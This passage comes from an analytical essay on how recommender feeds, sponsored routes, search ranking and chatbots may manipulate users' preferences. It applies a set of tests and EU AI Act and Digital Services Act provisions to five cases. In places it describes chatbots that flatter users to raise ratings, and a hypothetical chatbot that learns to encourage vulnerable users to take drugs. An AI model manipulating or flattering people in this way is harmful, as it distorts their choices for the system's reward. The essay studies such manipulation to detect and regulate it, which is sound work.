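Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither baseline distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app gradually got him to like them, his preferences would move far from both baselines, but he would welcome the change.

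Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how its recommendations would change a person and ask her permission first, as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a system could also change her meta-preferences (her preferences about what to prefer) and then get her permission honestly. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody yet knows how easily a recommender could change them.

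### Incentive: does training reward changing the user?

A designer can look for this problem before anyone uses the system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a system's situation as a causal influence diagram, with points for its decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, and arrows from causes to effects. If a chain of arrows runs from the decision through some fact to the reward, the system may have an incentive to control that fact. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram of a recommender system, one such chain runs through the user's preferences. A plain route search has no chain through the driver's tastes, because its reward is a short predicted travel time.

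The diagrams also suggest fixes. According to Ashton and Franklin's summary of work by Everitt and his co-authors, the incentive disappears if the system serves the preferences a user would have had if they had never used it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead leave the chain in place but prevent the algorithm from using it to increase its reward.

An incentive to change people isn't always bad. A language-learning app rewarded for its pupils' later test scores should change its pupils. The arrows in the diagram also don't show how strong an effect is, so a feed that could barely influence its users would have the same diagram as one that could transform them.

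The test can also miss harm. The diagram for a feed trained only on the next click has no chain running through users' later preferences, but the feed can still change its users, especially if the company keeps whichever version brings people back most often. The diagram therefore has to include the company's decisions about which versions to keep.

### Five cases

The results below depend on these assumptions. The fastest route minimises only travel time, while the sponsored route secretly favours roads that pass an advertiser. The search company also owns services that appear in its results. The feed trains on watch time and return visits. The chatbot has no sponsor, but its developer trains it partly on users' ratings.

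| Test | Fastest route | Sponsored route | Search ranking | Engagement feed | Chatbot's personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Passes | Fails | Doubtful where the company's own services compete | Fails for time that users didn't want to spend | Doubtful, because flattery can raise ratings |
| Disclosure | Passes | Probably fails once drivers see the time lost | Probably passes for a fair ranking | Unclear: people may know and keep scrolling | Unclear: depends on what the user learns |
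| Reasons | Passes if reviewers can check the times | Fails | Partly: the searcher can judge pages but not the order | Mostly fails | Partly: she can check what it includes but not what it omits |
| Refusal | Passes on familiar roads | Passes on familiar roads | Passes for searchers, fails for the sites it ranks | Passes for one post, doubtful for an evening | Usually passes |
| Endorsement | Hardly applies | Hardly applies | Matters when opinions change | Differs between people | Differs between people |
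| Baseline | Little change expected | Little change expected | Small for facts, possibly larger for opinions | Unknown without long trials | Unknown for daily use |
| Incentive | None to change tastes | None to change tastes | Depends on the training | Present | Present if training counts later ratings |

Counting how many tests a system passes would be a mistake, because one failure can be enough to make it steering. The sponsored route does well on the tests about preferences because it leaves the driver's preferences alone, but it is still steering because it fails the goal test by taking her somewhere for someone else's benefit. For the feed, an incentive to change users is a reason to look for steering, but only evidence about the users can show whether it happened. Many of the chatbot's test results depend on who is asking, so the same model could advise one person and steer another.

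### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

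This is close to the reasons test, with Dahl's comparison added. None of the seven tests requires significant harm, and that requirement excludes a lot of steering. A sponsored route that adds two minutes to a drive is steering, but it isn't illegal under Article 5. The article also concerns decisions, so it is hard to apply to a feed that changes someone's tastes over several years without any single decision that a court could examine. A chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs would be a much clearer case. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective, although lawyers could argue about whether a technique that software learned by itself is "purposefully" manipulative.

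The Digital Services Act sets no such threshold of harm for the design of platform interfaces. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. Its examples include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Both practices fail the refusal test. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection law.

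Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. This helps with the disclosure test, but a platform can name its criteria without publishing their weights. In the example from Twitter's code, someone who knew only that likes and replies both counted couldn't have predicted which post came first.

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can switch to that version, and researchers could use it as a baseline. But the baseline isn't neutral, because people keep following accounts that a ranked feed led them to, as happened in the experiment on X.

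### What outsiders can run

Outsiders can run the refusal test with little more than a phone and a stopwatch. The disclosure and reasons tests require volunteers and a way to change what they see. A browser extension can add a label or reorder a page without the company's help, as the experiments on search results did, but it can't change what most phone apps show. Surveys can test endorsement if participants also share a record of what the system showed them, since people rarely remember it accurately.

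To run the goal test, outsiders need many comparable cases and an independent measure of quality. To test a navigation app, for example, they would need travel times from another source and a list of the app's advertisers. Personal advice is harder to audit this way because a chatbot may answer differently when it knows more about the user. Testers would have to invent many detailed user profiles that differed in only one respect, such as how much the user seemed to want approval.

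A proper baseline test needs the company's cooperation, because someone has to assign people to different feeds for months and measure what they want before and after. Measuring performative power requires similar experiments and wouldn't show whether users welcomed the change. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. This data can show what people saw and did, but past records don't replace a randomised trial.

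The incentive test requires no users, but it depends on documents that outsiders rarely see. An auditor would need to know what the training rewards, how far into the future it counts those rewards, and which results decide whether the company keeps a new version. Published code, such as X's scoring formula, may help answer the first question but leave out the other two.
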